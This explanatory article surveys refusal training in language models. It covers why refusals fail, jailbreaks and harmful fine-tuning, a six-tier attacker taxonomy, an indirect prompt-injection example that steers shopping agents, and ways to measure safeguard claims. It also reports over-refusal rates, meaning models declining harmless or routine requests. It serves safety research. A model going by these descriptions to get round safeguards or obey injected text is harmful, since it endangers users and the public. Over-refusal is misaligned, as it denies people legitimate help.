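# What language model refusals can guarantee against each kind of user and attacker

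## What a refusal is and why its strength depends on who is asking

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request that its developer's policy rules out. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refuse, for example, when somebody asks how to make a bomb. Developers teach a model to refuse in a separate stage called refusal training, after it has learned most of what it can do.

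*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) points out that cybersecurity agencies in Germany, the United States and allied countries recommend this training against AI-assisted attacks, and so treat safe behaviour as something a model either has or lacks. But the strength of a refusal also depends on who is asking. Users and attackers fall into six tiers, from benign users to people who hold the model's files, with very different means of getting past the same refusal. A refusal almost always holds against someone who types a question and accepts the answer, but someone with the files on their own disk can remove the refusal behaviour whenever they choose.

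### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict text from an enormous collection. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. The chat version, which had been through refusal training, gave no harmful answers.

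Developers start with examples, written by people or another model, of the reply a good assistant would give to a dangerous request. Training then adjusts the weights to make these replies more probable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method. Engineers give a reasoning model the request together with the written policy, record its reasoning and answer, and discard the cases that a judge model finds unsafe. They then train on the request alone, with the recorded reasoning and answer as the target, so the trained model reasons about the policy without being shown it.

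In preference training, a grader scores or ranks several replies, and training makes the better ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a second model trained on people's choices. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip that model and train directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. OpenAI used to reward its models for refusing when they should. Since GPT-5 it has scored the content of the reply instead, with the reward $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ measures how much the reply helps and $s$ measures how well it keeps to the policy, both from 0 to 1. A reply with $s = 0$ gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal gets little because $h$ is low, so the model maximizes its reward by declining the dangerous part of a request and offering something safe.

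OpenAI changed the scheme because it was brittle. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two wordings of the same technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the more neutral wording and flatly refused the slightly more suspicious-sounding one. It had been trained to refuse based on a request's apparent intent, which the asker can change by rewording the request.

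Developers also train models against known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging input that get a model to give what it was supposed to refuse. Testers look for jailbreaks, and developers use what they find in further training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI built and ran the test itself, and a score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well the model resists an attacker who reads the refusal and tries something else.

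Nguyen and colleagues measured how well each method prevents prohibited answers and how often it causes over-refusal, which is declining what the policy allows. They took the base versions of three small open models and trained each in three ways: on plain examples, on examples with the reasoning written out, and on preference pairs (using a method called ORPO). They then sent 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts to measure the break rate (the share of attempts that obtain a prohibited answer) and 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous to measure the over-refusal rate.

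| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: break rate | over-refusal | Gemma-2-9B: break rate | over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: break rate | over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Examples | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Preference pairs | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

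Plain examples seem a poor choice here, since they cut the break rate by only 8 to 16 points and made two of the three models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts. Preference pairs did far better against attacks but still led to refusals on about a third of the harmless prompts. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the preference runs used a smaller data set. These are also small models with a modest amount of safety data, so the percentages don't show how a commercial chatbot would behave. The trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts probably does carry over, and it comes up again wherever a developer tightens a refusal.

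### What the training changes and what it leaves in place

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline a request, but it mostly leaves the knowledge needed to answer in the weights. The clearest evidence is that jailbreaks can produce accurate answers, which they could not do if the weights no longer held that knowledge.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) also offers some evidence from inside the models. The researchers stored a model's internal activations on a true statement, then swapped them one at a time into its run on a matching false statement. Where a swap pushed the verdict from "false" towards "true", that location carried the fact. Maps of these locations for the base and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven data sets, but the internal signal associated with refusing differed between the two versions.

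The facts in that experiment were things like which country a city is in, so applying the result to dangerous knowledge is an inference. The experiment also found new representations of knowledge that the base model lacked, which counts against the view that refusal training leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, classes the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing what is underneath as a hypothesis that depends on the model and the test method. For a safety claim, the cautious assumption is that the dangerous knowledge is still there after training.

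### Why refusals fail

The classic account is from 2023. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons, and both still frame the discussion.

One reason a model fails to refuse is called competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can be written so that refusing conflicts with the first two objectives. The other reason is called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so the model can process some kinds of input that resemble none of the refusal examples it was trained on, and it answers them instead of refusing.

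Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strongest safety-trained models then available, using only ordinary chat access. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 prompts taken from the developers' own safety testing, and on more than 96% of the prompts overall. Those success rates are too old to describe a 2026 model, but the argument has held up better. Wei and colleagues argued that more scale would not fix competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training optimises for. They also argued that scale could widen the mismatch, because a more capable model handles more kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. They recommended safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard.

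A model learns where to refuse from a finite set of cases. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that better data sharpens the boundary between refusing and answering, but that part of it remains exploitable because no model generalises perfectly. CNAS adds that developers can still make that part very hard to find.

### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues also found that safety training takes effect mainly in the first few words of a reply, which is a further weakness. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of harmful requests. When they made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Those few words had such a large effect because text that starts with an apology seldom goes on to give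 harmful instructions.

They then measured how far the trained model had moved from the base model at each position of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small after them, so little stopped the model from continuing a harmful answer once it was past those tokens. The break rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the harmful opening grew longer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

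This happens because training rarely shows the model how to recover after starting a harmful answer. People who write example refusals never start a harmful answer and then break off. Preference training with reinforcement learning grades the model's own replies, and once those nearly always open with an apology, there is rarely a harmful opening to penalise. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal, which made the model more robust against several common attacks.

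Later papers agree more about the problem of shallow alignment than about its cause. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to incomplete training, and finds traces of the base model's preferences well past the opening of a response, mostly in formatting and punctuation. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that an internal signal of harm persists throughout an answer and is clear at the tokens that mark the assistant's turn. This suggests that the model still detects harm late in an answer, but its trained behaviour does not respond to it.

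Several groups have tried to push the effect deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes how preference training is staged. Its measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe words between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the intervention early but has the model write an assessment and a decision before answering, instead of a stock apology. It still describes current models as shallow, so two years of repairs have apparently not changed the usual result. Nguyen and colleagues also found no method that met all three of their goals, which were to spread refusal over many parts of the model, preserve general ability, and keep behaviour correctable by small edits.

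### Three kinds of access, and the safeguards around a hosted model

Most users can only send prompts. They see the answers and can try again, but everything passes through the developer's servers. A fine-tuning customer can also train a private copy of the hosted model on their own data, without seeing the weights. A weight holder has downloaded or stolen the weights and can run and alter them at will.

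*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) matches each type of attacker with relevant defences. It lists refusal training only for attackers who send prompts. For attackers who supply training data, it lists safety tests after every update and restrictions on the fine-tuning service.

On a hosted model, refusal training is one safeguard among several. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, lists five practices: filtering the pretraining data, training after pretraining (which includes refusal training), monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release, which inform the other four. OpenAI combines several safeguards for Astra. The model's own refusals come first. Classifiers, which are separate models, run alongside and block requests or answers they classify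 as dangerous. OpenAI also uses offline detection to find abuse afterwards, and gives only selected users the most advanced cyber capabilities. It has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, so refusals now also depend on who is asking. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering defence in depth: when one safeguard fails, another may still catch the request.

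How many of these layers a person meets depends on their access.

| Safeguard | Person sending prompts | Fine-tuning customer | Weight holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data | In force | In force unless the customer's data restore the material | In force until the holder trains the material back in |
| Refusal training | In force as a tendency | Further training can weaken it | Further training can remove it |
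| Classifiers | In force | In force if the developer runs them on the private copy | Absent |
| Monitoring and account bans | In force | In force | Absent |
| Access control | In force | In force | Ends once the files are out |

Even all the safeguards together do not guarantee protection against misuse. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, Clifford writes of the available methods that "None are wholly reliable."

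### One request, three people

Suppose three people want Llama-2-7B to tell them how to break into a house, an example request from Qi and colleagues. The first types the request into a chat window, reads "I cannot fulfill your request" and gives up, so the refusal works.

The second person can use a service that will train a private copy of the model. In Qi and colleagues' test of this route, the chat version's break rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two small updates on a set of 100 harmful examples, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. The third person has the weights and can simply use the base model, whose break rate is 68.6%. Llama-2 is old and small, and a hosting company might well block the second person's data. Still, the same model's protection against the same request varies greatly depending on which of the three people is asking.

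A guarantee would have to hold no matter who asks or how often. Refusal training makes refusals likely but not certain, so even people who can only send prompts are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than that.

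The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the chatbots declined some requests at first, but within 12 hours of testing each had given investigators information that could assist attack planning. The exercise was small and used models that have since been replaced. Anthropic objected that it didn't show the chatbots gave more help than an ordinary web search, and the auditors granted that a controlled comparison would be useful. Still, even an accurate overall refusal rate for those chatbots would not have predicted the result, because such a rate doesn't specify how long the user keeps trying.

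"The model refuses" is too vague to be a safety claim. A safety claim should specify whom the refusal protects against, how much effort they would need to get past it, and how long the protection would last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks that includes similar detail. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the rating scores what an attacker gains over other tools, how widely the jailbreak applies, and how easy it is to find and to use.

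## Sorting the people a model faces into six tiers

Many AI developers' policies on severe misuse are vague about whom they mean to stop, so two developers can both claim to stop novices and have different people in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected every description of an attacker in the policies of twelve developers. Magic, a start-up, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and \$1 million on computing. Microsoft wrote of a "low-skilled actor" in its cyber policy without elaborating, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker.

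Six questions, asked in order, give a more exact description. The answers to the first three decide someone's tier, and the answers to the last three show how much harm to expect from people in it.

1. What does the person want? They may want an ordinary answer, the fun of seeing what the model will say, or help with something harmful.
2. What access do they have? Weight holders and fine-tuning customers belong to their tiers whatever they want. Everyone else can only send prompts.
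3. How skilled are they with language models? Among people who send prompts and want to get past a refusal, some can develop new jailbreaks and others have to borrow existing ones.
4. How much do they know about the harmful domain, such as microbiology or breaking into networks?
5. How much time and money will they spend?
6. How many such people are there?

Access comes before skill because the two are easy to confuse. Zhang's scale of technical sophistication goes from prompting to running a model oneself to changing the weights and beyond, so it partly measures access. Someone very good at jailbreaking hosted chatbots could score low on it.

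### Time, money and numbers

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) gives the attacker in its tests a budget of a fixed number of strategies and a fixed number of turns for each. Records of past crimes give a rough idea of realistic budgets. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than \$50,000 at 2026 prices. In an American data set, about one case in five took ten days or less to plan. Most of these cases predate chatbots, which may shorten planning.

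Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set similar limits. Their "novice" has less than \$30,000, and they count a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Because some people give up sooner than others, they describe willingness to spend time as a distribution, and combine it with a curve for the chance of success after a given time. In simplified form, the expected number of people who succeed is

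$$N \sum_t w(t)\,p(t)$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the tier, $w(t)$ is the share of them who will spend time $t$, and $p(t)$ is the chance that someone who spends that long succeeds.

The number of people can matter more than their skill. Suppose a model faces 10,000 low-effort misusers, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and 20 skilled jailbreakers, each with a 30% chance. On average, ten low-effort misusers and six skilled jailbreakers succeed. An earlier scaling policy from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raised a similar concern that giving weapons advice to people with an undergraduate science degree could greatly increase the number of people able to cause that sort of damage. The number of people, $N$, is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, since people planning harm don't identify themselves.

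### The six tiers

The people in this table are fictional, and the budgets are rough estimates.

| Tier | Example | Access | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benign user | A nurse checking the highest safe dose of a painkiller | Chat window | Minutes, on an ordinary account |
| 2. Boundary-pusher | A student trying to make a chatbot write something outrageous to show friends | Chat window | An evening, on an ordinary account |
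| 3. Low-effort misuser | A man who wants to get into his ex-partner's email, asks outright, then tries two tricks from a forum | Chat window | Hours or days, under \$100 |
| 4. Skilled jailbreaker | Someone who finds new jailbreaks and sells them | Chat window or programming interface | Weeks, and hundreds or thousands of dollars |
| 5. Fine-tuning customer | An engineer at an insurance company who trains a copy on old claims letters | Prompts and a fine-tuning service | Days, and tens to thousands of dollars |
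| 6. Weight holder | A hobbyist running a downloaded model at home | The model's files | From the price of a computer to millions of dollars |

The money needed at tier 4 depends heavily on the model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (July 2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous domains. They tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques on each model. Finding one universal jailbreak cost about \$58 for Grok 4.5 and about \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

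A low-effort misuser could afford \$58 but wouldn't have the toolkit, which took a skilled team to build, so these prices describe tier 4. They cover only some of the methods a tier 4 attacker might use, because Timm and colleagues left out those that adapt to the model's replies. Finding nothing on two models is therefore weaker evidence that those models would resist a skilled jailbreaker who adapts than that they would resist one who works through a fixed list.

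Budgets at tier 6 vary even more. Zhang puts the price of one data-centre graphics processor at about \$40,000 and the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning of an open model at \$1 million to \$10 million. But a small open model will run on hardware that many people already own.

### Why the tiers are not one ladder

Only tiers 1 to 4 come close to a ranking of danger, because the people in them have the same kind of access and differ in what they want and how well they can get it. Tiers 5 and 6 depend on access alone, so they can include people with any motive and any level of skill.

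A weight holder may be a complete novice who downloaded an open model after someone else had removed its refusals. A weight holder also isn't always better off than a skilled jailbreaker. Zhang cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones, so the weight holder's unrestricted model may also be less capable.

A fine-tuning customer may mean no harm. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their experiments that entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training. The insurance engineer could therefore end up with a copy that refuses less, without intending to. If the company then offers the copy to the public, everyone who uses it will get the weaker refusals, including people in tiers 2 to 4.

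Evidence about one tier does not always apply to another. A model that resists skilled jailbreakers will probably resist low-effort misusers too, since they use the same chat window and know fewer techniques. But a developer can't infer from that result whether the model's refusals would stop a customer with training access or a person with the weight files. The result also doesn't show how well the model serves benign users, because a model that refused everything would pass the same jailbreak test.

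### Skill with models and knowledge of the domain

Questions 3 and 4 cover two separate abilities. Anthropic makes the same distinction in describing the safeguards for its ASL-3 safety level, where it says that someone seeking weapons guidance would probably also need a jailbreak to get it. Knowing how to culture bacteria doesn't help much with jailbreaking a model, or vice versa.

Zhang describes two attackers whom a single scale of capability would group together, and whom a policy could call "moderately capable". One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, less than \$1,000 and several months, and has barely used AI beyond ordinary chatbots. The other is a criminal group of five who build their own tools around language models, have between \$50,000 and \$1 million, want results within a week, and know little about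 the systems they plan to attack.

A refusal affects them differently. The student would probably struggle to get past one and already has most of the knowledge, so a model could help with planning rather than knowledge. The criminals have a much better chance of getting past it and would gain the knowledge they lack. Zhang therefore suggests testing a model against the student's profile with planning tasks and participants who have expertise, and against the criminals' profile with knowledge questions over several sessions. A developer who merged the two profiles might recruit the wrong participants and get a reassuring result.

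The abilities are easy to confuse with one another, even in Zhang's scoring. Zhang places the student at the second level of technical sophistication, defined as running one's own model, although the student as described has almost no experience doing so.

Timm and colleagues provide some evidence of how much skill with models helps an attacker by itself. When experts chose the combinations of techniques, 385 of 500 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 231 of 500 and 18 of 1,000. The experts didn't tailor their choices to any one domain, so their advantage seems to come from knowing jailbreaks rather than chemistry or explosives.

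But someone with a working jailbreak still has to know what to ask. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) sorts harmful requests by the knowledge needed to think of them. A request is "simple" if a non-expert could think of it, however elaborate the wording, and "complex" if the idea depends on specialist knowledge that a layperson wouldn't know existed. A skilled jailbreaker with no background in the domain will probably start with simple requests, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. A weapons programme also needs some practical skills that people learn by doing and that are hard to convey in text.

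Models can still narrow the gap in knowledge. Zhang cites a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who only had internet search. So anyone who claims that refusals stop "novices" has to specify what they are novices at. Clymer and colleagues define novices by their experience in the harmful domain and their money, not by their skill with models, so an excellent jailbreaker who knows no biology counts as a novice in a biological safety case. Their argument assumes that members of the red team, who are hired to break the safeguards, are more competent on average than novices. That is reasonable for the typical novice but could fail for the excellent jailbreaker.

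### How security surveys sort attackers

Security researchers usually sort attackers by which part of the system they can reach. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's survey, for instance, lists seven attacker models, and the six tiers match only some of them.

| Attacker model in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Closest tier |
|---|---|
| Sends prompts and reads the answers | Boundary-pusher or low-effort misuser |
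| Sends many queries and improves them from the responses | Skilled jailbreaker |
| Supplies fine-tuning data, add-on weights or model updates | Fine-tuning customer with a harmful aim |
| Controls web pages, emails or files that a model may read | None |
| Influences the data that developers train on | None |
| Tampers with model files, software packages or plug-ins | None |
| Has privileged access inside the organisation | None, unless they leave with the weights |

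Sorting by access helps a developer decide where to put a defence. Signed files help against someone who tampers with software packages, and rate limits help against someone who sends thousands of queries. But these lists contain only attackers, so they leave out the nurse and any harm done by refusing her. They also put the bored student and the would-be poisoner in the same group, although a developer would want to treat them differently.

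The list of seven has no row for a person who simply downloads the weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) uses four classes of adversary. It discusses the removal of safety training from open weights under jailbreaks, which it places in the class that can influence a model only through its inputs. This groups people who can only send inputs with people who hold the weights, though their prospects are very different. A weight holder with a harmful aim faces no classifiers and, as the paper explains, has no reason to install a patch. Li and colleagues list four kinds of access, including direct access to the weights. They treat what an attacker knows as a separate dimension, but they mean knowledge of the task, the training set-up and the defences.

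In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) instead rate fifty attacks as low, medium or high in sophistication. An attack rates high if it needs special methods or deep knowledge of the model, and medium if it takes several steps but needs neither. This is closer to question 3, but the rating describes the attack rather than the person, who may be using a method somebody else worked out. It also doesn't account for knowledge of the harmful domain.

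The six tiers also leave out three kinds of attacker: insiders, people who plant bad training data, and Zingg and colleagues' fourth adversary, a developer who builds a model to work against its own users. They don't account for access to laboratories and equipment, which Zhang counts as a separate attribute and which may matter more than anything a chatbot could add. These omissions are acceptable for judging refusals, which only deal with what people ask for, but not for judging the security of a whole AI system.

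### Rules for hard cases

People have to be sorted separately for each model, because the same person can have different access to different models. Someone who has downloaded Llama-3.1-8B is a weight holder for that model but can only send prompts to GPT-6 Astra. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards could look for another model that will help. So a strong result for one model doesn't show that the attacker will fail.

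If someone fits two tiers for the same model, it is safer to place them in the one where refusals protect least. A hobbyist who develops new jailbreaks out of curiosity fits both the boundary-pusher and skilled jailbreaker tiers, but should count as a skilled jailbreaker because refusals have to withstand the same methods whatever the motive. The same hobbyist is a benign user when making an ordinary request, such as asking for a soup recipe.

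People also change tiers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts with ordinary prompts, plants text on a public web page, waits for a model to retrieve it, and uses the result to gain further access. In a more ordinary case, the man who wants his ex-partner's email might spend two weeks learning about jailbreaks, or give up on the chatbot and download an open model. A safety claim that covers several months should therefore account for every tier a person could reach in that time with the money they have, not just the one they start in.

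People who work together count as one person with the best skills any of them has. If the microbiology student teams up with a friend who is a skilled jailbreaker, the pair have the friend's skill with models, the student's knowledge of microbiology and their combined savings. A stranger who copies the friend's jailbreak from a forum is not part of the group and is still a low-effort misuser, although the refusal may now fail against them too, depending on how easily the jailbreak spreads.

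An attacker who hides instructions in a document that another person opens falls outside the tiers. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In Zingg and colleagues' example, a vendor hides text on a product page that makes other people's shopping agents (models that buy things for their users) choose a more expensive product. The user is benign, and a developer's policy wouldn't normally forbid buying a product, so there may be nothing to refuse. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend other defences, such as labelling where text came from and limiting the model's permissions to those its task requires.

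The two problems differ in whether the person who wrote the instructions is also the one using the model. A user who hides instructions in his own file and uploads it to get a prohibited answer is attempting a jailbreak, so questions 1 to 3 determine his tier as usual.

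## Stating a claim about protection and measuring it

Developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI technical report. Each developer currently chooses its own kind of claim, which matters because a model could refuse 99% of direct requests and still comply for most people who spend an afternoon rewording them.

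### Four forms of claim

The simplest claim is a refusal rate on direct requests, the share of plainly worded prohibited requests that a model declines. Measuring it takes only a list of requests and a way to grade the replies. The rate describes protection against people who ask once and give up. It means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests the model declines. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Refusing 62% of hazardous tasks would be respectable if a system refused 7% of routine tasks, but would mean almost nothing if it refused 74% of them.

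A break rate per attempt measures how often people succeed when they try to get round a refusal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives this rate for 54 models on two benchmarks, one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. The attacks are jailbreaks, some a single message and others a longer conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a break rate of 1.4% on the chemical benchmark and 2.9% on the biological one. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has rates of 5.7% and 6.2%.

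Against someone who can develop new jailbreaks, the time or money needed to find a universal one is more informative. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind Timm and colleagues' leaderboard, ranks models by the cost of jailbreaking them reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) measures the effort in hours. The company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders up to \$26,000 for a universal jailbreak, allows a rough conversion to money. If finding a good one takes a skilled person about 50 hours, the top prize comes to \$520 an hour.

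Any such figure depends on what counts as universal. Timm and colleagues' 75% threshold applied to any single domain, while Anthropic's public challenge required answers to all eight of its questions about chemical weapons. Converting one group's dollars into the other's hours therefore wouldn't make the models comparable.

A developer can also claim a limit on uplift, which is how much further a model takes someone toward a harmful goal than their other tools do. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* applied this principle to GPT-4. Expert participants received a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, so the study measured what the model could add if its refusals failed completely.

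The choice of baseline can change how much harm a chatbot seems to add. Anthropic counts only harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. The same chatbot would probably seem to add less when compared with the tools of 2026, which include capable open models. Anyone who claims "little uplift" should therefore name the tools they assume people already have.

These forms of claim need different tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes benchmarks; red-teaming, in which people attack a system and adapt to its replies; and controlled studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. Benchmarks are suited to measuring refusal rates and break rates, red-teaming to measuring the effort an attack takes, and controlled studies to measuring uplift.

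The table matches the forms to the six tiers. The wording and figures in the last column are invented.

| Tier | Most useful form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign user | Refusal rate on permitted requests | The model declines fewer than 1% of ordinary medical questions |
| Boundary-pusher | Break rate over a realistic number of attempts | Someone who makes 25 attempts succeeds less than 10% of the time |
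| Low-effort misuser | Refusal rate on direct requests, and break rate for public jailbreaks | The model declines 99% of direct requests, and public jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time |
| Skilled jailbreaker | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | A skilled team needs at least 200 hours |
| Fine-tuning customer | Refusal rate and break rate on the customer's copy | The break rate stays below 2% after any training the service accepts |
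| Weight holder | Limit on uplift, measured without safeguards | Novices using the unrestricted model do no better than novices using a search engine |

Readers can learn almost nothing from a break rate about someone who has the model's weights, because only the model's capability limits what that person can get from it.

### The wording of Anthropic's promise

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model might significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Its policy required measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that capability, but set no numerical target. Anthropic concedes that "it is difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for robustness because nobody has yet shown AI helping individuals build such weapons, so there are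 no real statistics for estimating the risk.

Anthropic instead read the policy as requiring it to identify the routes by which a model is most likely to help someone build a weapon, and to put significant obstacles on those routes. It rejected stricter readings under which it would have to block every conceivable route or stop every attempt. It expects an attacker who isn't an expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks that keep the answers detailed and accurate. It admits that protection is weaker when a small amount of help would be enough.

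The disclosure is useful because it shows which attackers the promise leaves out, but "significant obstacles" is hard to test. Anthropic may be right that nobody can put a number on the risk of catastrophe, but it could still have promised a minimum number of hours that skilled people would need to get past its classifiers. It had already measured this for an earlier version.

The policy's red-teaming requirement has the same problem. Testers had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to "consistently" obtain information that "greatly" increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other tools. To be testable, the requirement would need to replace "highly unlikely" with a probability, "consistently" with a share of questions and "greatly" with an amount of uplift.

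Anthropic did give one figure, saying it expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is a suitable measure of protection against low-effort misusers, who depend on jailbreaks that other people find. But over a 60-day project, it could still allow 6 to 12 days of access. The figure is reassuring only if the attacker needs continuous help and can't save up questions for the days when a jailbreak works. Anthropic thinks brief help is less likely to be enough, but says it isn't confident about this.

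### The five steps of the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out steps for supporting such a claim with evidence. The Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, published it before changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Anthropic's report illustrates each step here.

1. State the requirement. A developer turns a rule for users into a demand on its own safeguards. "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks". The Institute recommends naming the attackers and the assumptions too. Anthropic named people with a basic technical education and assumed that they would need prolonged help.

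2. List the safeguards. The Institute sorts them by what they do. System safeguards stop a person who has access from obtaining dangerous help, as Anthropic's refusal training and classifiers are meant to do. Access safeguards keep some people out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time, and Anthropic's bug bounty and its procedure for repairing classifiers belong here. The Institute leaves out security against theft of the weights, so a developer that completes all five steps may still have no argument about a thief.

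3. Gather evidence and write it down. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, tests on fixed sets of prompts, and automated attacks. The Institute considers it important that outsiders either produce some of this evidence or assess what the developer has produced.

4. Plan to check again. New jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at release. Anthropic committed to reassessing at least once a year, and also before offering a new form of access, such as fine-tuning, that could make safeguards harder to enforce.

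5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The developer writes an argument that its safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it, shows it to outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic published a redacted report of this kind. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* goes further and introduces the worked safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

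The research paper behind these steps, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. The steps don't include a pass mark, and the developer both writes the requirement and decides whether the evidence meets it, so a company could follow the whole process carefully and still end up with a weak claim. Outside review helps only if the reviewers also question the requirement.

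Recent evidence suggests that a yearly check is too infrequent. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that some models' scores on a test of refusals on biological questions change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers keep adjusting the safeguards around their models. A published refusal rate should therefore include the date of the test.

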